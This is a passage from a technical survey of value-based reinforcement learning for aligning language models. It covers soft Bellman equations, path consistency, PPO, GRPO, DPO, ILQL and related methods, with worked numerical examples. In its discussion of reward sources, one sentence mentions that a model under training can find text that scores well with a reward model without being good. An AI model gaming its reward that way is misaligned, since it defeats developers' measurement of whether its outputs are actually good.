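# Off-policy and token-level value learning for aligning language models

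## Text generation as a series of decisions, and the goal of alignment training

Off-policy and token-level value learning are ways of training a language model further once it has learned to predict text. Developers want such a model to be helpful, to avoid harmful answers or to solve problems correctly. They express these goals as a reward, a number that scores what the model writes. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that learns from rewards, then makes high-scoring text more likely. Its two main traditions are policy-based methods, which adjust behaviour directly, and value-based methods, which estimate how good each situation or choice is and derive the behaviour from those estimates (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*).

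Reinforcement learning for language models relies almost entirely on policy-based methods. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes value-based approaches to language-model reasoning as largely unexplored, even though they seem well suited to it in theory. The apparent fit comes from treating text generation as a series of decisions.

### Prefixes, tokens and logits

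A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the model has so far written "The capital is". The prompt and those three words together form the prefix, and the model must now choose the next token. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the prefix is the state and the token is the action. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the response,

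$$s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (x, y_1, \dots, y_t).$$

The next state is the old prefix with the chosen token appended. Generation stops when the model emits a special end-of-response token or reaches a length limit. Text generation is an unusually simple decision problem because only the model's own choice is random. If the model chooses "Canberra", the next prefix always ends in "Canberra", whereas a robot that decides to step forward may slip. Conversations with several turns are less simple because, as Yuan and colleagues note, the state after the last token of a turn also contains the user's next message, which the model did not write.

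The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability the model gives to token $a$ at prefix $s$. The network does not output probabilities directly. It outputs a raw score, the logit $\ell(s,a)$, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum:

$$\pi_\ell(a \mid s) = \exp\big(\ell(s,a) - v_\ell(s)\big), \qquad v_\ell(s) = \ln \sum_{a'} \exp \ell(s,a').$$

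The term $v_\ell(s)$ is the log-partition. With a three-token vocabulary and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the log-partition is about 2.41 and the probabilities are roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 10 to all three logits raises the log-partition by 10 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ordinary text generation makes no use of this freedom to shift the logits, but value-based methods use it to represent how good a prefix is.

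The return is the sum of the rewards from a given point to the end of the response. Reinforcement learning elsewhere usually discounts later rewards. Lambert reports in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that virtually all implementations for language models trained on human preferences omit this discount, because the reward scores the response as a whole and there is no principled reason to weight some tokens less than others. The value of a prefix under a policy is the expected return if the policy continues from there. The action value is the expected return if a particular token comes next and the policy continues after it. The token's advantage is its action value minus the value of the prefix.

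Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model finishes "The capital is" with "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" otherwise, and never corrects itself, the prefix has a value of 0.6. "Canberra" then has an action value of 1 and an advantage of +0.4, and "Sydney" has an action value of 0 and an advantage of −0.6. "The", at the start, would have an advantage close to zero, because most answers begin with it, whether right or wrong. The problem of working out which tokens made an answer right or wrong is called credit assignment.

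### Where the reward comes from

For qualities such as helpfulness or tact nobody can write down a formula, so developers collect comparisons. An annotator, human or increasingly another language model, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of one beating the other depends only on the gap:

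$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 1 means that the higher-scoring response is preferred about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95%. To learn the scores, developers take a language model, replace its token output with a small layer that produces a single number at the end of the response, and train it to minimise $-\ln \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The resulting reward model can score responses that no annotator has seen. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so a score of 4 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

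In mathematics and programming, the reward can come directly from a program that compares a final answer with the known solution, runs unit tests on generated code or checks a formal proof, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Liu and colleagues credit such verifiable rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning. These rewards have a fixed meaning and need no annotators once the checker exists, but they are limited to tasks for which somebody can build one. A reward model can be used for nearly any task, but its scores are approximate, and a model under training can find text that scores well without being good.

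Rewards also differ in how often they arrive. Both kinds above usually judge a finished response. To express such a score as token-level rewards, *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) assigns it to the last token and gives every earlier token a reward of zero. In a conversation or a task with tools, a reward may come at the end of each turn, for example when a tool call succeeds. Process reward models, which Lambert describes, grade each step in a chain of reasoning, and a reward for every token is possible in principle. The frequency matters a good deal for learning, because a training method that receives one score for several thousand tokens has to infer which of them contributed to that score.

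### The objective

Maximising the reward alone would let the model drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Training therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this training stage. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In token-level form the KL-regularised objective is

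$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left( r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \right)\right],$$

where the average runs over prompts and over responses that $\pi$ itself generates. Note that the second term is present at every token even when the reward comes only at the end.

The coefficient β sets the strength of the pull back towards the reference model. For whole responses the best possible policy has a known form,

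$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

with $R(x,y)$ for the total reward of the response and $Z(x)$ for the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, one with a reward of 1 and the other with 0. At β = 10 the optimal policy picks the better answer 52% of the time, at β = 1 it does so 73% of the time, and at β = 0.1 almost always. An answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward. The formula also shows why the arbitrary zero point of a reward model does no harm at the optimum: a constant added to every score for a prompt disappears into $Z(x)$.

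The formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is too large to compute. The various training methods are largely different ways of avoiding this computation. Value-based methods do so by using the values of prefixes, which are defined in terms of the regularised return, the reward minus the KL penalty. The soft value $V(s)$ is the best regularised return attainable from prefix $s$, and the action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected regularised return after choosing token $a$ at $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.

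Lambert observes that many training set-ups for reasoning with verifiable rewards now drop the penalty by setting β = 0. Methods that build on the formula for $\pi^*$ cannot do this, because the formula divides by β.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Three existing methods serve as the usual points of comparison.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) needs a set of prompts and a way to score responses. The model generates a response to each prompt, and a second network, the critic, predicts the value at every prefix of the response. PPO uses the reward and these predictions to compute an advantage for each token, then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. It clips the objective so that a batch stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved more than a set fraction in the desired direction. Each round updates both the policy and the critic. Lambert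 counts four models in PPO: the policy, reference model, reward model and critic. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts three, leaving out the reward model, and adds that the critic is often as large as the policy.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes the critic. The model generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and every token in a response receives that response's advantage. GRPO updates only the policy, but it also keeps the reference model in memory, plus a reward model where no automatic checker is available. Unlike PPO, it requires several responses per prompt, and if they all receive the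 same reward, their advantages are zero and the group provides no reward signal.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from the 2023 paper *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), does without both the reward model and the generation of new responses. It takes a fixed set of preference pairs and minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

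which is the Bradley–Terry loss with log-probability ratios in place of scores. DPO updates only the policy. It needs the policy and the reference model, though Lambert notes that one can compute the reference model's probabilities once in advance and cut peak memory by half.

### Fresh, stale and fixed data

These methods also differ in whose text they learn from. On-policy learning uses responses that the current model has just generated. Off-policy learning uses responses from an earlier version of the model, a different model or a human writer. Offline learning is off-policy learning from a dataset fixed before training starts, as in standard DPO.

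PPO and GRPO are derived as on-policy methods, because the gradient they estimate is an average over the current model's responses. Each update changes the model, which makes the previous batch slightly out of date. Engineers tolerate some of this mismatch. Lambert says one to four gradient steps per batch are common, and many systems generate new responses while still training on the previous ones. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give another reason to regard typical training as off-policy: the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. The usual remedy is importance sampling, which reweights data by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that produced it. This works while the two probabilities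 are close, but it requires a record of the original probabilities, which does not exist for human-written text.

Engineers accept these complications because generating fresh responses is slow. Each token depends on the ones before it, so in ordinary generation a response of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 runs of the network, one after another. Evaluating a finished response is much faster because, as Han and Hu point out, one run gives the probabilities of all its tokens in parallel. Generation also uses the hardware inefficiently, since the processor spends much of its time loading the model's weights from memory for each new token. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that one round of generation for a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model takes 15 to 20 minutes.

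The share of each training step spent generating responses depends on the task. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, collected earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%. Their own measurements were lower, at 49% for ordinary workloads and 58% for long chains of reasoning, which they attributed to shorter responses. Part of this time is spent waiting for the longest response in the batch. Although generation takes so much of the training time, standard practice is to discard the responses after the corresponding updates (*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, 2026).

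*REVO* (2026) illustrates how much time reuse could save. It is a method for distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, but the same calculation applies in this slightly different setting. Generation took about 70% of each step with one update per batch, and about 32% with ten. If generating a batch takes equally long in both cases, ten updates take a little over twice as long as one. Whether an update on old text teaches the model as much as one on new text depends on the training method.

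### Why learn values instead

Value-based methods have an advantage here because they rely on the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a prefix to the reward for the next token and the value of the prefix that follows. The equation holds at a given prefix no matter who wrote it, so stored responses can reveal inconsistencies in the model's estimates without reweighting by probabilities. The data still has to cover the kinds of text that matter. Lambert cites several comparisons in which reinforcement learning narrowly beats DPO, and one suspected cause is that DPO learns from the responses of older or different models. A value-based method trained on the same stored text could have the same problem.

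Clavier and colleagues acknowledge that earlier techniques, such as Direct Reward Optimization and Contrastive Policy Gradient, already learn from old responses without importance sampling. But these techniques treat the whole response as one action, so they cannot use a reward for an individual token or turn even when one is available. GRPO usually gives every token in a response the same advantage, and PPO needs a critic to distinguish between tokens. An action value rates one token at one prefix, and Yuan and colleagues point out that a language model already produces a number for each token at each prefix, the logit. If training can make the logits behave as action values, the model can assign credit to single tokens without a second network.

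The data can be simpler as well. DPO needs two responses to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better, and these comparisons usually have to be collected deliberately. A value-based loss, such as the one from Clavier and colleagues, needs only a prompt, one response and its reward, which a log of programs and their unit-test results already provides.

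## The soft Bellman equation and the value of an unfinished response

The worth of a token depends on the prefix it leads to, and the worth of a prefix depends on the tokens that can follow it. The soft Bellman equation ties the two together. "Soft" refers to the effect of the KL penalty, which replaces a hard choice of the single best token with a weighting over all tokens. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, write the equation for text generation as three linked formulas:

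$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'),$$

$$V(s) = \beta \ln \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big),$$

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) \exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta\big).$$

Here $s'$ is the prefix $s$ with token $a$ appended, and $V$ is zero once the response has ended. The formula for $Q$ follows directly from its definition as the token's own reward plus the best regularised return available afterwards. The formulas for $V$ and $\pi^*$ need a derivation, which is easiest to start at the end of the response.

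### Working back from the last token

Take a prefix with room for only one more token. Nothing follows that token, so $Q(s,a) = r(s,a)$, and the task is to find the probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left(Q(s,a) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right).$$

Putting all the probability on the highest-scoring token would maximise the reward but could incur a large penalty. To find the best compromise, let $N = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$ and define $\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)/N$. Taking logarithms gives $Q(s,a) = \beta \ln N + \beta \ln(\pi^*(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s))$. After substituting this for $Q$, the reference probabilities cancel and the whole expression becomes

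$$\beta \ln N - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \ln N$ does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best choice is therefore $\pi = \pi^*$, and the best attainable value is $\beta \ln N$, as in the formulas above.

One token earlier, the best return available after each possible choice, $V(s')$, is already known from the previous step. Each token is therefore worth $r(s,a) + V(s')$, and choosing among the tokens is the same maximisation with these new values. Repeating this step solves the problem back to the prompt. Clavier and colleagues prove the equation by this backward induction, and the optimal policy is unique because every step has a single maximiser.

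Nobody could run the induction on a real model because there are too many possible responses. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion responses of just two tokens. Practical methods therefore fit approximate values to a sample of responses.

The derivation does explain why language models can do without a discount. In a task with no fixed end, a discount $\gamma$ below 1 guarantees a solution. Each pass through the Bellman equation shrinks the largest error in the value estimates by at least the factor $\gamma$, so repeated passes converge to a single answer. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) use this argument for the soft equation in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, but the argument fails at $\gamma = 1$. Backward induction does not need it, because a response has a maximum length, so the induction starts from a real last token and reaches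 the prompt in a finite number of steps. Clavier and colleagues conclude that $\gamma = 1$ is safe. Avoiding a discount is useful because even one of 0.99 would shrink a reward at the end of a 1,000-token response to about 0.004% of its size by the time it reached the prompt.

### The same policy as reweighting whole responses

The token-level policy turns out to be the same distribution as the optimal policy for whole responses, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$. To check this, multiply its token probabilities along a response of $T$ tokens. The reference factors combine into $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and the exponents add up to

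$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big) = \frac{R(x,y) - V(x)}{\beta}.$$

Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the value of the prompt remains. The result is $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp((R(x,y) - V(x))/\beta)$, which matches the earlier formula if $V(x) = \beta \ln Z(x)$. The soft value of the prompt is therefore the log of the intractable constant $Z(x)$, scaled by $\beta$.

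Conversely, Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, derive the token-level policy from the formula for whole responses, using the sum and product rules of probability. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, prove a version of the formula for unfinished responses. The optimal policy's probability of producing a prefix $s$ is the reference model's probability times $\exp((V(s) - V(x))/\beta)$. A prefix is therefore more likely under the optimal policy than under the reference model exactly when its value exceeds that of the prompt.

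Values also have a formula that does not refer to other values. Exponentiating the equation for $V$ gives

$$\exp(V(s)/\beta) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\exp(r(s,a)/\beta)\exp(V(s')/\beta),$$

which is a plain average over the reference model's next token. Applying the same step to $V(s')$, and so on to the end of the response, leaves an average over complete continuations. When the reward comes only at the end,

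$$V(s) = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(R/\beta) \mid s\big].$$

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this known result, and *PITA* (2025) uses it to steer a model during generation. The formula is slightly surprising because $V$ is the return of the best possible policy, yet one can calculate it from the reference model's completions alone.

In principle, one could estimate a value by having the reference model finish a prefix many times, exponentiating the rewards, averaging them and taking the logarithm. On hard problems this requires many samples. Suppose the reference model finds the correct answer 1% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and β is 0.1. The average reward is 0.01, but the soft value is 0.54 because the rare successes dominate the average of the exponentials. A batch of 100 completions has a 37% chance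 of containing no successes, which would make the estimate zero.

Cohen and colleagues interpret the formula in terms of probability. They give success a reward of 0 and failure a reward of −1, so $\exp(R/\beta)$ lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability that a response passes a test. $V(s)/\beta$ is then the logarithm of the probability that the reference model's continuation passes, and $\pi^*$ is the reference model conditioned on passing. At β = 0.1, a wrong answer has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing, so the optimal policy in the example just given would be right 99.6% of the time. It would also keep the correct solutions in the same proportions as the reference model, whereas maximising the reward alone would give no reason to keep more than one of them.

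### A two-token example

A very small case shows how soft values differ from averages. The vocabulary consists of the tokens A and B, every response has two tokens, the reference model picks each token half the time, and β = 1. The rewards are 2 for AA, 0 for AB, 1 for BA and 1 for BB. If the reference model writes the second token, the average reward is 1 after A and also 1 after B. The soft values are different:

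$$V(\text{A}) = \ln\big(\tfrac12 e^{2} + \tfrac12 e^{0}\big) = 1.434, \qquad V(\text{B}) = \ln\big(\tfrac12 e^{1} + \tfrac12 e^{1}\big) = 1,$$

$$V(\text{prompt}) = \ln\big(\tfrac12 e^{1.434} + \tfrac12 e^{1}\big) = 1.240, \qquad \pi^*(\text{A}) = \tfrac12 e^{1.434 - 1.240} = 0.607.$$

The optimal policy favors A because the second token can still change the reward. After A, it picks a second A 88% of the time, which raises the average reward to 1.762. Subtracting the penalty of 0.328 for moving away from the reference model's even split leaves a value of 1.434. After B, both tokens earn the same reward, so deviating gains nothing and the value stays at 1. The plain average treats the bad ending AB as equally likely as AA, although a well-trained model would mostly avoid AB.

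When β is large compared with the differences in reward, the soft value is roughly the average reward plus the variance divided by 2β. After A the variance is 1, so at β = 1 this approximation gives 1.5, close to the exact value of 1.434. Cohen and colleagues note that the soft value approaches the average reward as β grows and the highest attainable reward as β approaches zero. As β falls from 10 to 0.1, $V(\text{A})$ rises from 1.05 to 1.93 while $V(\text{B})$ stays at 1, and the probability of starting with A rises from 50.1% to more than 99.9%.

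Valuing variety this way would be too risky if the outcome depended on chance. If a coin flip chose the second token, $V(\text{A})$ would be only 1, so random replies from users or tools need separate treatment.

The example also shows how values assign credit. A token's advantage $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ equals $\beta \ln(\pi^*(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s))$, by the formula for $\pi^*$.

| Response | Reward | Probability under π* | Advantage of first token | Advantage of second token |
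|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 53.4% | +0.194 | +0.566 |
| AB | 0 | 7.2% | +0.194 | −1.434 |
| BA | 1 | 19.7% | −0.240 | 0 |
| BB | 1 | 19.7% | −0.240 | 0 |

AB receives zero reward, but its first token still has a positive advantage because the mistake was in the second token. With these four responses as its group, GRPO would give both tokens the same negative advantage.

### Three quantities called "the value"

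Papers on language models use "the value" of a prefix to mean at least three quantities, sometimes with the same symbol. The table gives all three for the example. In the table, the current policy is a partly trained model that follows A with another A 70% of the time and otherwise still chooses evenly.

| Quantity | After A | After B | At the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward under the reference model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
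| Regularised value of the current policy | 1.318 | 1 | 1.159 |
| Optimal soft value | 1.434 | 1 | 1.240 |

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) define the value of an unfinished response as its average reward under the reference model, although they write it as $V^\star$, which usually denotes an optimal value. They train a separate scorer to predict this value and use the scores to steer a frozen model. Like the formula for $\pi^*$, their rule multiplies each token's reference probability by the exponential of its scaled value. In the example, the rule would leave the first token at 50–50 and, after A, choose A 88% of the time.

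Cohen and colleagues show that the KL-regularised objective of any policy equals $V(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, the value of the prompt minus a penalty for differing from the optimal policy. This penalty is the loss from steering by average reward, which achieves 1.217 here against an optimum of 1.240. The gap can be much wider on hard problems. Suppose one opening leads the reference model to a correct answer, with reward 1, 1% of the time and to a reward of 0 otherwise, while another always earns partial credit of 0.02. If the reference model picks the two openings equally often and β = 0.1, the optimal policy chooses the first opening 99% of the time, while steering by average reward chooses it only 48% of the time.

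Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal, but for a different objective, which scores each token as if the reference model would write everything after it. They acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than optimising the whole response. Zhou and colleagues construct simple problems in which the rule provably fails to maximise the reward or to stay close to the reference model.

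It is harder to tell how much the choice of value matters in practice. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues' method is more accurate than controlled decoding and stays closer to the reference model. But it also differs from controlled decoding in collecting new data during training and predicting a distribution of rewards instead of a single average. On a path-finding task designed to expose a shortcut that models learn in pre-training, the two methods do about equally well.

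PPO's critic learns the value of the current policy. Yuan and colleagues describe the critic as estimating the return after subtracting the KL penalty, assuming that the current policy continues. This value changes whenever the policy does. In the example, $V^\pi(\text{A})$ starts at 1, reaches 1.318 when the policy chooses a second A 70% of the time and peaks at 1.434 at the optimum. If training overshoots until the policy always chooses A, the value falls to 1.307 because the penalty outweighs the extra reward. Nachum and colleagues note that the critic in such methods must track this changing value to reduce the noise in the policy's updates.

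The optimal soft value, by contrast, stays fixed throughout training because it depends only on the rewards, the reference model and β. Zhou and colleagues can therefore train their predictor by ordinary supervised learning on the rewards of the reference model's completions. The predictor estimates the distribution of those rewards, which does not depend on β, so they can use one trained predictor for many values of β.

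Differences in notation add some further confusion. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, include the term $\beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ in $Q$, which suits treating logits as action values. Their $Q(\text{prompt}, \text{A})$ would be 0.741 instead of 1.434, although $V$ and the policy are the same. Choi and colleagues divide $V$ by $\beta$, which makes no difference in this example, where $\beta = 1$, but would matter for any other $\beta$.

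### Path consistency

The equation for $V(s)$ involves every possible next token, whereas a stored response contains only one. Combining the formulas for $Q$ and $\pi^*$ removes the difficulty. Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$, substituting $r(s,a) + V(s')$ for $Q(s,a)$ and rearranging gives

$$V(s) - V(s') = r(s,a) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

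This relation involves only the token that actually occurs. Summing it from position $t$ to the end of the response cancels the intermediate values, as before:

$$V(s_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{T}\left(r(s_k,a_k) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)}\right).$$

Stopping the sum earlier, at some prefix $s_m$, gives $V(s_t) - V(s_m)$ on the left. Nachum and colleagues introduced this property, path consistency, in 2017 for a closely related objective that rewards randomness instead of closeness to a reference model. They tested their algorithm on a synthetic decision tree and on small tasks such as copying or reversing a string of characters, where it outperformed the actor-critic and Q-learning baselines. Clavier and colleagues derive the version for language models with a KL penalty.

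The four responses in the example all give the same value for the prompt:

| Response | Reward | ln(π*/π_ref) for the response | Reward minus log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | +0.760 | 1.240 |
| AB | 0 | −1.240 | 1.240 |
| BA | 1 | −0.240 | 1.240 |
| BB | 1 | −0.240 | 1.240 |

AB is a poor response that the optimal policy rarely generates, but it satisfies the equation just as AA does, because its low probability under $\pi^*$ exactly offsets its low reward. The equation holds for text from any source because it contains no average over responses.

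By contrast, the Bellman equation for the current policy's value holds only on average over the tokens that this policy would choose. For example, the reference model's value after A is 1, but the two possible endings earn 2 and 0. If nine out of ten stored responses that begin with A continued with another A, averaging their rewards would give 1.8, which is wrong for the reference model. Correcting the error would require importance sampling. Classical Q-learning, which has no KL or randomness term, has a related problem when it sums rewards over several steps. As Nachum and colleagues point out, the rewards that follow a suboptimal action do not relate to its optimal values. In the soft version, the log-ratio corrects for this.

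The converse, which Nachum and colleagues prove, matters most for training. If a policy and a value function satisfy the one-step relation for every prefix and token, they must be optimal. A learning algorithm can therefore start with arbitrary estimates and reduce the Bellman residual, the amount by which the estimates violate the equation.

It matters that the equation must hold for every prefix and every token. Suppose the dataset contains only AA. The untrained reference model satisfies the equation with a value of 2 for both the prompt and the prefix A, since all its log-ratios are zero. Adding AB to the data reveals the mistake, because with the same policy and values, the equation after A would now require 2 to equal 0. Training has to make A more likely than B at that point to remove the contradiction, so the low-scoring response is as informative as the high-scoring one.

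## Where the action values are stored: extra networks, probabilities or logits

Path consistency relates three numbers at every token: the value of the prefix before the token, the value of the prefix that includes it, and the token's probability. A pre-trained language model outputs only the probability, so training on this equation requires choosing which outputs of which network will serve as the values. That choice determines how many large networks must fit in memory and whether a second one has to run while the model generates text.

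### A separate network that steers a frozen model

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, divide the work between two networks. One is a language model that they fine-tune on the stored text in the ordinary way. Its probabilities, $\pi_b$, approximate the behaviour policy, the standard name for whoever or whatever produced the data. The other is a transformer with three heads, which are small output layers on top of a shared network. Two heads predict $Q$ and one predicts $V$. Their method, ILQL, trains these heads to minimise

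$$\sum_t \Big[\big(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big)^2 + L_\tau\big(\hat Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big)\Big], \qquad L_\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2.$$

The first term is a squared Bellman residual with a discount $\gamma$. The second fits $V$ to the action values by expectile regression, which penalises errors in one direction more than in the other. $\hat Q$ is the lower of the two predictions for $Q$, taken from a slowly updated copy of the network. At $\tau = 0.5$, the fitted value is the average over the stored tokens. At $\tau = 0.9$, the loss penalises an underestimate nine times as much as an equally large overestimate. If half the stored responses continue with a token worth 1 and half with a token worth 0, the fitted value is 0.9. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best token in the data, without a search over tokens that the data does not contain.

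Snell and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a hypothetical set of movie comments. Most comments that begin "The movie wasn't" are negative, but the most positive comments in the set also begin that way. A value that averages over the data steers the model away from "wasn't", while a high expectile, passed back from token to token, leads it to the most positive comments.

The full loss has one more term, $-\alpha \ln \mathrm{softmax}(Q)(a_t)$, which is the ordinary next-token loss with action values in place of logits. The behaviour model gives a little probability to many tokens that never follow a given prefix in the data, and the other two terms do nothing to restrain the values of those tokens. The extra term pushes them down. To generate text, ILQL then samples from

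$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_b(a \mid s)\exp\big(\eta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big),$$

where the multiplier $\eta$ plays the part of $1/\beta$ and can change without retraining. $V(s)$ is the same for every token at a prefix, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The formula resembles the one for $\pi^*$, but ILQL's values contain no KL penalty, so the result is not the optimal policy of the KL-regularised objective.

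Training uses three transformers, including the slowly updated copy, and takes about twice as long as supervised fine-tuning. Generation uses two. Snell and colleagues also tried to remove the need for the second network by distilling the values into a single policy, which they fine-tuned on stored tokens, each weighted by the exponential of its advantage. On a question-asking task, the distilled policy's best score was slightly worse (−5.96, against −5.57 with two networks), and its scores varied about six times as much across training settings.

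Q♯, the method of Zhou and colleagues, also steers a frozen model, but its stored quantity leads to the exact soft value. If the reward is 0 or 1 and comes at the end, the reward distribution that the value network predicts reduces to a single number, the probability $p(s,a)$ that the reference model succeeds after choosing token $a$ at prefix $s$. A classifier can learn it from finished responses with the usual cross-entropy loss, $-R\ln p - (1-R)\ln(1-p)$, and the action value follows from

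$$Q(s,a) = \beta \ln\big(1 - p(s,a) + p(s,a)\,e^{1/\beta}\big).$$

The targets are observed rewards instead of the network's own later predictions, so a wrong value at one prefix does not spread to earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues prove that the method converges to the optimal policy under mild assumptions. Its weakness is that small prediction errors can change the action values substantially when β is small. At β = 0.1, a classifier that predicts 0.1% when the true probability is 1% lowers the action value from 0.54 to 0.31.

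Running a second large network at every token is slow, so later work has tried to run it less often. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score only the most likely candidate tokens, and only at prefixes where the base model is uncertain about the next token. They got the best balance of quality and speed by steering between 20% and 80% of tokens.

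### A value network beside the policy

Another group of methods changes the policy itself and uses the value network mainly during training. Two papers from late 2024 present nearly the same algorithm. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DQO, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) introduces OREO.

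Write $g_t = r_t - \beta\ln(\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t))$ for the regularised reward of one token and $G_t = g_t + g_{t+1} + \dots + g_T$ for the sum to the end of the response. With DQO in its best-performing setting, both methods build on the same pair of losses:

$$L_V(\phi) = \sum_t \big(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\big)^2, \qquad L_\pi(\theta) = \sum_t \big(V_\phi(s_t) - g_t - \mathrm{sg}[G_{t+1}]\big)^2.$$

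Both losses square the same quantity, the amount by which path consistency fails from position $t$ onwards. The first loss updates the value network, with parameters $\phi$, and the second updates the policy, with parameters $\theta$. The stop-gradient, written sg, tells training to treat its argument as a constant. Without it, the last token of a 1,000-token response would receive a gradient from all 1,000 error terms and the first token from only one.

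Suppose the value network predicts 0.5 at some prefix, the response earns 1, and the policy still equals the reference model, so the penalty terms are zero. The residual is −0.5, and the policy loss moves it toward zero by making the chosen token more likely. PPO would also make this token more likely, because the response earned more than predicted, but this loss stops doing so once β times the log-probability ratio equals this 0.5 difference.

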